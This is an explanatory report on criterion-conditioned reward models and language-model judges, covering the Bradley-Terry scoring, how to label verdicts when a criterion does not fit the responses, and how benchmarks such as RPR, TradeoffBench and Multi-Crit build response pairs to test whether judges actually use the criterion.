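# Testing how reward models behave when the evaluation criterion does not fit the responses

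## Reward models that are given a criterion to judge by

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use reward models when people cannot read every response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour, the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model can also rank several responses to one prompt so that the user sees only the top one.

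Most reward models learn a single, unwritten standard of quality from past human choices. A criterion-conditioned reward model instead takes the standard as input, along with the responses. The standard can be a criterion, which is a short statement of what should count in the comparison, such as "is concise", or a rubric, which is a list of criteria to use together. The same model can then serve a user who wants short answers and a user who wants long ones. The weakness is that the criterion may not fit the responses. It may not settle which response is better, or may settle it wrongly, and this report uses "mismatch" for both cases.

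### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

Reward models are trained on response pairs, each made up of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a record of which response a person chose. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to keep basil alive indoors. Response A is a long step-by-step guide that gives a reason for every step. Response B is two friendly sentences about a sunny windowsill and damp soil. Both are correct, and an annotator has to pick one.

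To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write q for the prompt and r(q, y) for the score of response y. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = σ( r(q, A) − r(q, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers the guide. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

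Training adjusts the model to match its probabilities to the recorded choices, using the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected) for each pair. With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the guide and 1.70 if the annotator chose the two sentences, so training changes the scores much more in the second case. When many people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest where the score difference equals the log-odds of their split. An 82 to 18 split in favour of A gives a difference of about 1.5, and an even split gives zero.

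### Adding the criterion

This scheme can include a criterion c in two ways. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models of both kinds in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*.

In pointwise judging, the model reads one response at a time, and r(q, y) becomes r(c, q, y). The Bradley-Terry formula stays as it was, with the criterion in both terms. These invented scores for the basil pair show what a well-behaved pointwise model might return:

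| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "is concise" | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| "gives steps" | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| "is grammatical" | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "cites case law" | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

"Is concise" favours B and "gives steps" favours A. "Is grammatical" favours neither because both responses satisfy it, and "cites case law" favours neither because it has no bearing on houseplants. The formula gives the same probability for these last two criteria because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. A real model will rarely produce an exact tie, so a system that simply picks the higher score will use even a small gap to choose a winner under "cites case law", just as it would under "is concise".

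In pairwise judging, the model takes both responses together and returns one number, r(c, q, A, B), which σ converts into the probability that a given one of the two wins. This lets the model compare the responses directly, which matters for many criteria. Whether a two-sentence response counts as concise, or a guide as detailed, depends on the other response. Jia and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter language model both pairwise and pointwise and tested it on topics held out of training. Where the criterion agreed with the user's original choice, the pairwise version picked the right response 97.0% of the time and the pointwise version 78.4%. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers reward models for text, images and other media, also reports a clear advantage for the pairwise method in models that generate their verdicts as text.

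The pairwise method also has drawbacks. Ranking eight responses takes eight pointwise scores but 28 pairwise comparisons. Swapping A and B in a pointwise model only changes the sign of the score difference, but nothing in r(c, q, A, B) guarantees this, and some pairwise models favour whichever response comes first. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on every question in both orders and excluded two from part of the analysis because of severe position bias.

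When a rubric has several criteria, the developer must also decide how to combine them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an itemised method, in which the judge checks one response against one criterion at a time. A weighted sum gives each response a total, and comparing the two totals gives the pairwise verdict. Alternatively, the developer can give the model the full list and let it weigh the criteria internally, which the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) calls implicit aggregation. The developer then doesn't have to set weights, but can't see how the model traded one criterion against another. If the rubric for the basil pair is "is concise" and "gives steps" with equal weights, yes-or-no scoring produces a tie, but a model that weighs the criteria internally will probably still choose one response.

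### Trained reward models and prompted judges

Trained reward models and language-model judges both do this work, but they are built differently. A trained reward model starts as a language model. Its developers typically add a small output layer, which produces the score from the model's internal state at the end of the text, and then train the whole model on preference pairs. A language-model judge needs no such training. A developer instead writes instructions for a general language model. The best-known template, which Lambert reprints, contains instructions to act as an impartial judge and a list of qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It also includes a warning against favouring longer answers and a request for a verdict of A, B or tie.

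Judges and trained reward models receive the criterion in different ways. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested both and published the wording they used. Their judges were explicitly told to rate the response only on the stated criterion and to ignore everything else, including overall quality. Their trained reward models received the criterion as extra text before the conversation, and the output layer then produced a number as usual. A judge can therefore use its general ability to follow instructions, while a trained reward model may have learned from thousands of pairs that included no criterion, and what it learned from them competes with the criterion in determining the score.

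The boundary is blurred. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places two more families between and alongside these: generative reward models, trained to write out their reasoning before the verdict, and rubric-aware judges, which draw up criteria and then check the responses against them. Authors also use the names loosely, and Lambert puts "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" under one heading.

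### Why supply a criterion at all

Without a criterion, people often disagree about which response is better. Pitis and colleagues, citing work from 2023, report that human annotators agree on about 65% of two-way comparisons when the context is unspecified, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If annotators split in the same proportion on every comparison, 65% agreement would correspond to a split of roughly 77 to 23. Even a model that always picked the majority's choice would then disagree with a randomly chosen annotator about a quarter of the time.

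Careless annotation explains some of this, but the larger cause seems to be missing information. Pitis and colleagues borrow a term from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is meant to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Most preference judgments are not basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. An annotator who does not know this has to guess, and the reward model then learns the guess.

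Jia and colleagues looked for a shared standard in 10,794 comparisons that users of the LMArena website had made on creative and everyday questions. Two annotators re-read 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them. The researchers then had a language model propose criteria that would explain a win for either side, and used automatic clustering to try to separate the criteria behind actual winners from those behind losers. Similar criteria appeared behind both, and the clusters matched the two groups no better than chance (0.001 on an index where 1 is perfect). Seven conventional reward models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on these comparisons, though their scores on a mainly correctness-based benchmark ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%.

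A single shared score cannot represent users who disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal response, another prefers a casual one, and the model learns nearly equal scores that serve neither. Similarly, in the basil pair, a first-time gardener may want the guide while someone in a shop wants the two sentences. If there are equally many of each, the best Bradley-Terry score difference is zero. With the criterion in the input, the model can learn a large score difference in favor of the response each user prefers.

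The best recent evidence for this approach comes from Cao and colleagues, who separated what a judge perceives in two responses from how much weight it gives each perception. On 21 comparisons they picked for disagreement, seven human raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on narrower questions, such as which response was more specific. Language-model judges showed the same gap. On a pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific. So a criterion removes much of the disagreement by making judges answer the same question.

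Specifying a criterion does not remove all disagreement. The human sample is tiny, and some attributes are harder to judge than others. When two language-model judges disagreed on the winner, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. For agreement between judges, "is concise" is a safer criterion than "is accurate".

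### Where criteria come from, and why they often fit badly

Some criteria come from users. The leaderboard that Jia and colleagues built re-ranks chatbots by a preference that the visitor states, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) draws its criteria from a collection of individual users' questions and histories. Other criteria come from a system's designers. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 general principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, reasoning that a customer-service bot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail. Specialised fields need criteria from experts. *PRBench* (2025) collects expert rubrics for law and finance, and a lawyer's rubric could sensibly include "cites case law".

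Language models now write many criteria too, because expert time is expensive. GPT-4o, which Jia and colleagues used for their analysis, produced 95,511 distinct criteria.

Whether a criterion fits a pair of responses depends less on who wrote it than on what the writer had seen. GPT-4o saw the prompt and both responses and had to explain why one might win, so its criteria fit their own pairs almost by design. *SibylSense* (2026) has the same aim and instructs its rubric-writing model to avoid criteria that both responses satisfy. The annotators for *RubricBench* saw only the prompt, so that the responses could not bias their idea of a good answer. However, a sound requirement written this way may turn out to be one that both responses meet. A user or designer who writes a standing preference has seen neither the prompt nor the responses.

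According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, rubrics written for one case often fail on other tasks and datasets. General criteria transfer better but distinguish the responses in fewer pairs. If a share p of responses satisfy a yes-or-no criterion, two responses drawn independently will differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. For example, if 95% of responses are grammatical, "is grammatical" distinguishes the responses in fewer than one pair in ten. Criteria of degree, such as "is concise", distinguish more pairs because two responses seldom have exactly the same length, though the difference may be too small to matter.

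Weighting the criteria in a rubric does not fix a mismatch between a criterion and the responses. A rubric might give "is grammatical" many points because grammar is important. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that such points express how much a criterion should count, not how well it distinguishes the responses being judged. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and treats the relevant qualities and their weights as properties of the particular prompt and pair, which nobody can infer before seeing them. If that is right, a criterion fixed in advance is always a guess about which qualities will matter.

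Yet many applications need fixed criteria. To rank chatbots for a user who prefers "a step-by-step structure", Jia and colleagues applied that one criterion to responses to 522 questions on 87 topics, from politics to art. The criterion suits the basil question well, but when the request is for a poem, the reward model may have to choose between two responses that contain no steps.

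## Deciding what the right verdict is when the criterion does not fit

When a reward model has to choose between two poems under the criterion "gives steps", a tester must decide what the model should have done before marking its choice right or wrong. The verdict that a test counts as correct is the label. If the criterion fits, the label is the response that meets it better. If it does not fit, the model could keep its earlier verdict, flip it, call a tie, defer, or fall back on general quality, which means picking the response people would prefer if no criterion were stated.

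Ties and deferrals are easy to confuse. Two responses tie when they are equal on everything the criteria measure. A model should defer when the responses differ but the criteria don't determine which difference matters more.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

The table applies these verdicts to the basil pair, in which A is the step-by-step guide and B is the two friendly sentences. The third column shows the label when the criterion is used alone. The fourth shows the label when a tester adds the criterion to "gives steps", which favours A.

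| Kind | Example | Alone | With "gives steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "cites case law" | tie, or general quality | keep A |
| Satisfied by both | "is grammatical" | tie, or general quality | keep A |
| Inapplicable | "if the plant is toxic to cats, warns the owner" | tie, or general quality | keep A |
| Opposed | "is concise" | flip to B | defer |
| Mixed list | "explains its reasons" and "is concise" | defer | defer |
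| Underspecified | "suits a beginner" | defer | defer |
| Nonsensical | "tastes of Tuesday" | tie, or general quality | keep A |

An irrelevant criterion does no harm if the model recognises it as irrelevant, but it can if the model finds some way to apply it. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rubric for factual consistency, which suits question answering but may be irrelevant or even harmful for judging a story. It also proves that for any finite list of numerical criteria, there is some standard of quality that no weighted sum of those criteria predicts better than a constant would. The proof shows only that such a standard exists, not how often real users hold one.

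A criterion is inapplicable when it contains a condition that turns out to be false. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on web tasks such as buying organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic. It leaves out any criterion whose condition is false and divides the points earned by the points available on the rest. When two responses are compared, leaving the criterion out matters most if the condition holds for only one of them. Suppose the criterion is "if it recommends fertiliser, gives the dose", response A recommends fertiliser without a dose, response B never mentions fertiliser, and each passes two of the three other criteria. A scores 2/4. B wins with 2/3 if the judge leaves the criterion out, but ties with 2/4 if the judge counts it as failed.

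An opposed criterion favours the response that lost under the original criterion. Replacing "gives steps" with "is concise" should therefore flip the verdict from A to B. But negating a criterion doesn't always flip the verdict. "Is ungrammatical" is as useless for the basil pair as "is grammatical", because both responses are grammatical.

Underspecified criteria have several reasonable readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, with terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions understand these terms differently, and the paper points out that a judge must pick one interpretation to apply them. Similarly, "suits a beginner" could favour the guide for its detail or the two sentences for their simplicity. A tester can defend a strict label here only if every reasonable reading gives the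 same winner.

The right verdict for a nonsense criterion depends on its exact wording. Pitis and colleagues requested both nonsensical responses and random ratings in their criterion, so they counted 50% agreement with the original preferences as ideal. That ideal does not automatically apply to "Tastes of Tuesday", which includes no request for randomness.

### Whether to fall back on general quality

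Designers differ on what a model should do when the criterion gives no reason to prefer either response. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) built a reward model that first labels the rubric as helpful or misleading. If the label is "misleading", the model judges the pair again without the rubric. The human preference is the right answer whatever the rubric contains.

Falling back on general preferences when the rubric does not fit makes sense if the rubric is only a tool for predicting what people prefer, since an ill-fitting rubric should not make those predictions worse. It also suits a system that must show the user one of two responses. Someone with a standing preference for step-by-step answers who asks for a poem presumably still wants the better poem, and choosing at random would ignore what else the model has learned about poems.

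One argument against the fallback is that testers cannot use the pair to distinguish a model that considered "cites case law" and found it irrelevant from a criterion-blind model, whose verdict does not depend on the criterion. If general quality is the label, both models give the same answer. The fallback also conflicts with instructions like those that Pitis and colleagues gave their judges, to rate on the stated criterion and ignore overall quality.

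Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, raise a problem of legitimacy. When none of the stated principles favours either response, no known principle can explain the choice, which may be idiosyncratic or meaningless. This matters in practice for subjective questions, where people already disagree about general quality. On a leaderboard for users who want steps, every fallback verdict adds the model's default preference to a ranking that should reflect those users' preferences.

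Much of the disagreement is about the criterion's purpose. Suppose most people prefer the basil guide but one user asks for concision. If the aim is to serve that user, "is concise" works as intended when it leads the model to choose B. Kawabata and Sugawara would count the same criterion as misleading, because they define a misleading rubric by the human choice. So the fallback seems right for selecting a response to show and wrong for a leaderboard built on a stated preference. Testers can avoid the dispute by writing the rule into the prompt, for instance "if the criterion does not separate the responses, choose the better one overall". Without such a rule, reporting these pairs separately is fairer than marking either answer wrong.

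### When the verdict should stay and when it should move

A change to the criteria is material if it changes the label. A reliable model should change its verdict when the change is material and keep it when the change is immaterial.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A model that ignores the criterion is perfectly stable, and a model that reacts to every new phrase will catch most material changes. A test of only one requirement can therefore give a useless model a high score, and training on only one could produce such a model.

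Testers also can't tell whether a change is material by reading the criteria alone. Adding "is concise" to "gives steps" creates a conflict in the basil pair, but it would only have confirmed the winner if the shorter response had been the one with the steps. The size of the edit doesn't help much either, since inserting "not" can reverse a verdict, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact.

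### Mixed lists and the set of allowed weights

Mixed lists need a more exact treatment because the right verdict depends on how much each criterion counts. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, supply one. For each criterion k, let x_k be +1 if it favours A, −1 if it favours B, and 0 if it favours neither. Together these numbers form the criterion-difference vector x. Each criterion also has a weight w_k, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The overall difference between the responses is then

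w·x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d,

where d is the number of criteria. A positive value favours A and a negative value favours B.

A rubric seldom fixes the weights exactly, so Pan and colleagues work with W, the set of all weightings the rubric allows. They find the smallest and largest values of w·x over W. A has what they call specification support if the smallest value is above zero, and B has it if the largest is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric supports no strict winner.

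Suppose the rubric for the basil pair is "gives steps", "explains its reasons" and "is concise". The first two criteria favour A and the third favours B, so x = (1, 1, −1).

| Weights (steps, reasons, concise) | w·x | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.2 | B |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | A |

If the rubric allows both of the first two weightings, neither response has support and the right verdict is to defer. Declaring equal weights reduces W to the last row, and A wins. Because the weights add up to 1, w·x here equals 1 − 2w_3, so A wins whenever concision carries less than half the weight. For A to win, a user therefore needs to say only that concision matters less than the other two criteria combined.

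Equal weights amount to a majority vote among the criteria that separate the responses, so they cannot produce a winner when the vote is even. In Pan and colleagues' example, two answers to a question about getting to campus are each ahead on two of four criteria. One weighting favors the first answer by 0.70 to 0.30, the opposite weighting favors the second by the same margin, and equal weights give a tie. If every x_k is zero, so no criterion separates the responses, no weighting can produce a winner, and a strict verdict needs some consideration from outside the rubric.

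A test designer may give all criteria equal weight, but this is an extra premise. Jia and colleagues adopt it, and keep most of the original criteria so that the label does not change. A designer who wants to avoid assuming weights can use the strict Pareto rule, under which a response wins only if at least one criterion favours it and none favours the other response. Whenever criteria conflict, the correct verdict is then to defer. A reward model that outputs a single number cannot express deferral, because a difference near zero could also mean a tie. For such models, the designer has to declare weights or leave the conflicts out of the test score.

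Human judgments give some idea of how much an extra premise increases disagreement with people's choices. Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to 30,425 comparisons in HUMAINE, a dataset with human judgments on four criteria and on the overall winner. The rule decided 78.0% of them, and where the person had also named an overall winner, it disagreed with that choice 0.9% of the time. Adding the premise that the weights lie between 0.20 and 0.40 decided another 756 comparisons, all with three criteria against one. Disagreement on these was 3.9%, about four times as high, but people still sided with the three criteria in the great majority of cases.

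### Whose scores go into the comparison

All of this assumes the tester knows which response each criterion favours. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge this for response pairs from two safety datasets, using 21 principles. They call the result consensus when at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other, conflict when two principles favour different responses, and indifference when no principle favours either. Conflict occurred in 15–20% of pairs.

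Even when there was a consensus among the principles, the human annotators had chosen the other response in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes it as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. Both descriptions seem too harsh, because the annotators were not working from those 21 principles.

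Another possible explanation is that annotators who seem to defy a consensus are following their own reading of the responses. Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When they used each person's own criterion scores, the outcome contradicted that person's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other three raters' scores instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. The 0.6% may be too low, because raters may have adjusted their criterion scores to match their overall choice. Even so, a label is safest when it rests on criteria that different people score alike.

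### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to check whether language-model judges decline to pick a winner when the rubric doesn't support one. They used simple tasks, such as addition, unit conversion and deciding which of two numbers is larger, to rule out disputes over scoring. A program checks every response on five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair, both responses correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but only A includes all the required facts and only B stays within the word limit.

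The benchmark has 4,200 pairs from 700 tasks. In 2,566 of them one response wins under the Pareto rule, in 289 the responses are equal, and in 1,345 the criteria conflict. For the main experiment the researchers removed the text and gave each judge only a list showing, for each of five criteria, whether A was ahead, B was ahead or neither was. They explained the Pareto rule, offered separate answers for "equal" and "underdetermined", and banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

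Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every one of the 2,855 control pairs right. They still picked winners in many of the conflicts:

| Judge | Conflicts with an unsupported winner | Same response picked in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
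| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |

The last column shows the number of conflicts in which a judge chose the same response after the researchers swapped A and B. The six judges made 577 such choices in total, all for the response that was ahead on more criteria. They had in effect applied the banned majority rule. If the researchers had declared equal weights, all 577 choices would have been correct.

The majority rule does not explain every model's choices. GLM-4-9B chose the first response in both orders on 766 conflicts, which is position bias. Mistral-Small-24B picked the majority's winner only when it came first, so none of its choices stayed the same when the order was swapped.

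Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors. The researchers tested three models on all 243 possible lists of five entries, in both orders, in three formats and with three random seeds. The models made 2 errors in 9,720 judgments of conflicts with reasoning switched on, compared with 2,075 errors with it switched off. In one of the two errors, EXAONE-4.0-32B identified a four-to-one conflict but still chose the majority's winner.

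When the researchers did not tell OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol how to resolve conflicts, it seemed to do far worse. It read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, 400 presentations in all, and named a winner in 176. In 119 of these (29.8% of the 400), it never stated the premise that would justify its choice. When the researchers gave it the Pareto rule for the same texts, it deferred in all 400.

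The 2 errors in 9,720 therefore measure how well reasoning models follow a stated rule on exact inputs, while the 29.8% measures how often one strong model fills a gap in the rubric without disclosing it. Naming a winner broke no instruction in the second test, and the prompt allowed an explanation but did not require one. The model wrote no explanation in 52 of the 119 cases, so a prompt that asked the model to state its premise might well have produced a lower figure. The model's choices followed the balance of votes. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 5.4% of one-against-one conflicts and in 95.8% of four-against-one conflicts, and when it named a winner on an uneven vote, it always sided with the majority.

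A stated rule does not help if the judge scores the criteria differently from people. On 23 MultiPref pairs, four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted and on which response each one favored. Even with the Pareto rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations of these pairs, and the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Every one of these verdicts followed correctly from the model's own criterion scores, which did not show the conflict that the raters saw.

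## Building response pairs whose winner depends on the criterion

Even if every label is correct, the criterion must affect which response wins for a test to show that a model uses it. Suppose a tester pairs response A, the step-by-step basil guide, with a response that recommends keeping the plant in a dark cupboard. A wins under "gives steps", "is accurate", "suits a beginner" and almost any other criterion a user might choose, so a model that ignores the criterion would get all of these items right.

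Attaching a criterion to every item doesn't solve this. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Bench, a test set for judges that accept custom criteria. It has 200 prompts, each with five responses, one for every score from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues formed all ten possible pairs for each prompt, 2,000 in total, and labelled the higher-scoring response as the winner. In six of the ten pairs, the scores differ by at least two points. A response that earns 1 out of 5 on its criterion is probably poor in other ways too, so a model can often reject it without knowing the criterion.

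Pitis and colleagues ran nine models on Preference Bench with and without the criterion to measure how much it matters. They did the same on their own dataset, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), in which every response pair comes with two criteria that favour opposite responses. The table shows the accuracy of five of the nine models.

| Model | Preference Bench, without criterion | Preference Bench, with | RPR, without criterion | RPR, with |
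|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 86.0% | 50.2% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 91.6% | 92.9% | 51.6% | 92.5% |
| UltraRM 13B | 88.8% | 91.0% | 52.3% | 87.6% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 95.0% | 95.1% | 50.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.1% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 67.9% |

The criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on Preference Bench by 0.6 points out of a possible 14.6. On RPR, it raised accuracy by 39.9 points out of a possible 49.8. Prometheus-2, which Kim and colleagues had trained on data like Preference Bench, had the best score on Preference Bench but ranked seventh of the nine models on RPR. A high score on Preference Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the criterion.

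All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current judges. But the contrast between the datasets comes from how their designers built the pairs, so it would also affect a test of newer models.

### Constructing the RPR pairs

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the criteria and the responses. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and kept the 42,000 that had no explicitly correct answer. This matters because a correct answer beats a wrong one under most criteria.

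For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six of 40 quality categories, such as "Economic Feasibility" and "Humor and Entertainment Value", and wrote two specific criteria. The instructions banned superficial criteria like "provides a detailed response" and direct opposites such as brevity and elaboration. With unrelated criteria, two good responses can have different strengths.

GPT-4 Turbo then wrote two responses, each intended to win under a different criterion. It also gave each response a secondary quality from one of the unused categories, so the two would read as if different models had written them.

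A language model then filtered the proposals by checking that the prompt was complete, that each response clearly won under its own criterion, that reasonable people might hold either criterion, and that both responses were good. Pitis and colleagues told it that most proposals would be invalid and that it should reject doubtful ones. About 32,000 pairs passed.

They also made a second version of the dataset, replacing each criterion with a scenario of up to 100 words about the user's situation. The scenario was meant to imply the criterion without stating it. They then filtered the data again and dropped the whole pair if either half failed. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

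Dropping whole pairs keeps the test balanced. A model that ignores the criterion picks the same response under both criteria, so it is right exactly once, even if one response is much better overall.

In one item, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is the use of verified facts about nutrition and history, and the second is discussion of the effect on the food industry. The first response covers vitamin C, fibre and the pizza's origin in 1960s Canada. The second covers sales, customer choice and supply chains. Both responses passed the quality filter, although each is a single paragraph introducing an essay rather than the five-paragraph essay requested.

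The item also shows how easy RPR can be. The second criterion and the second response both contain the word "economic", so a model could pick the winner by matching words. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they favored clear labels over difficulty. A high score on RPR shows that a model takes the criterion into account, but not that it could apply a more demanding one.

The scenarios are harder, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on them was 74.8%. Even so, the first pizza scenario describes a student who wants "credible nutritional information and historical context", which nearly repeats the criterion.

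To check the labels, Pitis and colleagues judged 100 items from each version without seeing the labels. They agreed with the label on 97% of the criteria items and 95% of the scenario items (95% confidence interval for the scenarios, 90.7% to 99.3%). These figures may be slightly high, since people who design a dataset are likely to read its criteria as intended.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extended the reversal from two responses to four. For each of 1,097 requests, Zhou and Li generated four responses in different styles and rewrote the request four ways, so that only one response suits each version. A model that ignores the differences between the versions would get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and would pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The highest scores among 24 reward models were 69.97% and 49.27%, respectively. The scores may be low partly because the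 model has to infer the preferred style from the request. For example, one user wants "armed robbery" explained for a teenagers' safety workshop, which calls for a casual style.

### Pairs with human labels

Testers can also have people write the criteria and decide the winners. *Omni-Reward* did this for its test set, Omni-RewardBench, which covers nine tasks, including text chat, image editing and 3D objects. Three PhD students wrote the criteria in their own words, with an average of 2.7 criteria per pair of text responses and 7.6 per pair of generated images. All three then independently labelled each item as a win for one response or a tie.

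They discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and then another 15% because they could not agree on the winner. The final set has 3,725 items. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.701. Removing disputed items makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes some of the criteria hardest to apply.

The annotators judged each criterion separately, so one response may win under all the criteria for its pair. A model that ignores the criterion could get every item for such a pair right.

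Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, selected for reversals more directly. They started with 3,538 pairs of responses to questions about images. They removed most pairs with very unequal lengths and, for reasoning questions, pairs in which only one response was correct. They also removed every pair for which three strong judges agreed on the overall winner. This left 707 pairs, which nine PhD students compared on one criterion at a time. The finished benchmark has 425 pairs, and in 315 of them at least two criteria favour different responses.

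Removing pairs on which strong judges agree is a simple way to exclude obvious winners. But the three judges that Xiong and colleagues used as a filter were also among the 25 models they tested. The filter may have put those three at a disadvantage by removing pairs that were easy for them.

Testing on the conflicting pairs exposed a weakness that average accuracy did not show. UnifiedReward-7B, a judge trained on overall preferences, was right on 55.2% of criteria for open-ended questions. But in 83.5% of the open-ended pairs with a conflict, it chose the same response under criteria that favoured opposite responses. Many of its correct judgments must therefore have come from a default preference that happened to match the label.

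### The attribution ratio

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) offers a way to estimate how much the quality gap between two responses depends on a criterion. The aim is to produce better training data for chatbots. If the preferred response cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is longer, the preference alone doesn't indicate which of these features training should reinforce.

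Their method starts from a criterion. A language model writes requests for which the criterion should matter, and a pool of models produces 20 responses to each. A judge that sees the criterion scores every response from 1 to 10 on how well it complies. A second, blind judge scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. For a pair of responses, Δ_A is the difference between their compliance scores and Δ_B the difference between their overall scores. The attribution ratio is

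AR = Δ_A / (max(Δ_A, Δ_B) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

One of their examples asks which drug for high triglycerides is safe for a patient worried about muscle damage. The criterion requires the answer to be omega-3 fatty acids. A response that named them scored 9 for compliance and 8 overall, while a fluent response that named fenofibrate scored 1 and 6. The difference is Δ_A = 8 for compliance and Δ_B = 2 overall, so the ratio is 8/8 = 1. If the differences had been 2 and 5, the ratio would have been 2/5 = 0.4, and Wang and colleagues would have rejected the pair because they require at least 0.6.

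The ratio equals 1 whenever Δ_A is at least as large as Δ_B, so it is not literally the share of the gap that the criterion caused. Differences of 8 and 8 get the same ratio as 8 and 2, although the winner in the first case is obvious without the criterion. Wang and colleagues use the ratio only to rank pairs. Their two judges were the same model with different prompts, so they may share biases. When Wang and colleagues replaced the blind judge with three other models on 50 pairs, the ranking stayed similar, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84.

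Some evidence suggests that the ratio helps select training pairs. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, a chatbot trained with the full method scored 35.0%, compared with 31.3% for one trained without the ratio. Each figure comes from a single training run.

However, these pairs would make a poor test of criterion use because Wang and colleagues also require Δ_B to be above zero. The preferred response must win on overall quality as well as on the criterion. That is sensible for training a chatbot, but it means the blind judge favours the labelled winner in every pair they keep, so a criterion-blind model with the same preferences would score 100%.

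A test designer can still use the two scores but should select pairs with a large Δ_A and a Δ_B near or below zero. The ratio is 1 for all such pairs, so the designer has to check Δ_B directly.

### A checklist for the finished test

1. Models should score close to 50% without the criterion. A higher score means that some winners are recognisable without it. On 1,000 pairs, guessing will usually give between 47% and 53%. Random labels would also produce 50%, so people need to confirm that the criterion settles the winner. If a pair has only one criterion, the tester should try to add another that reverses the label. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) does something similar with examples of a user's past choices. It swaps the winner and loser in some examples, and keeps the edited set only if every user profile consistent with it prefers the other response. *DyCoRM* (2026), which covers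 generated images, recommends reporting what proportion of cases reverse in this way.

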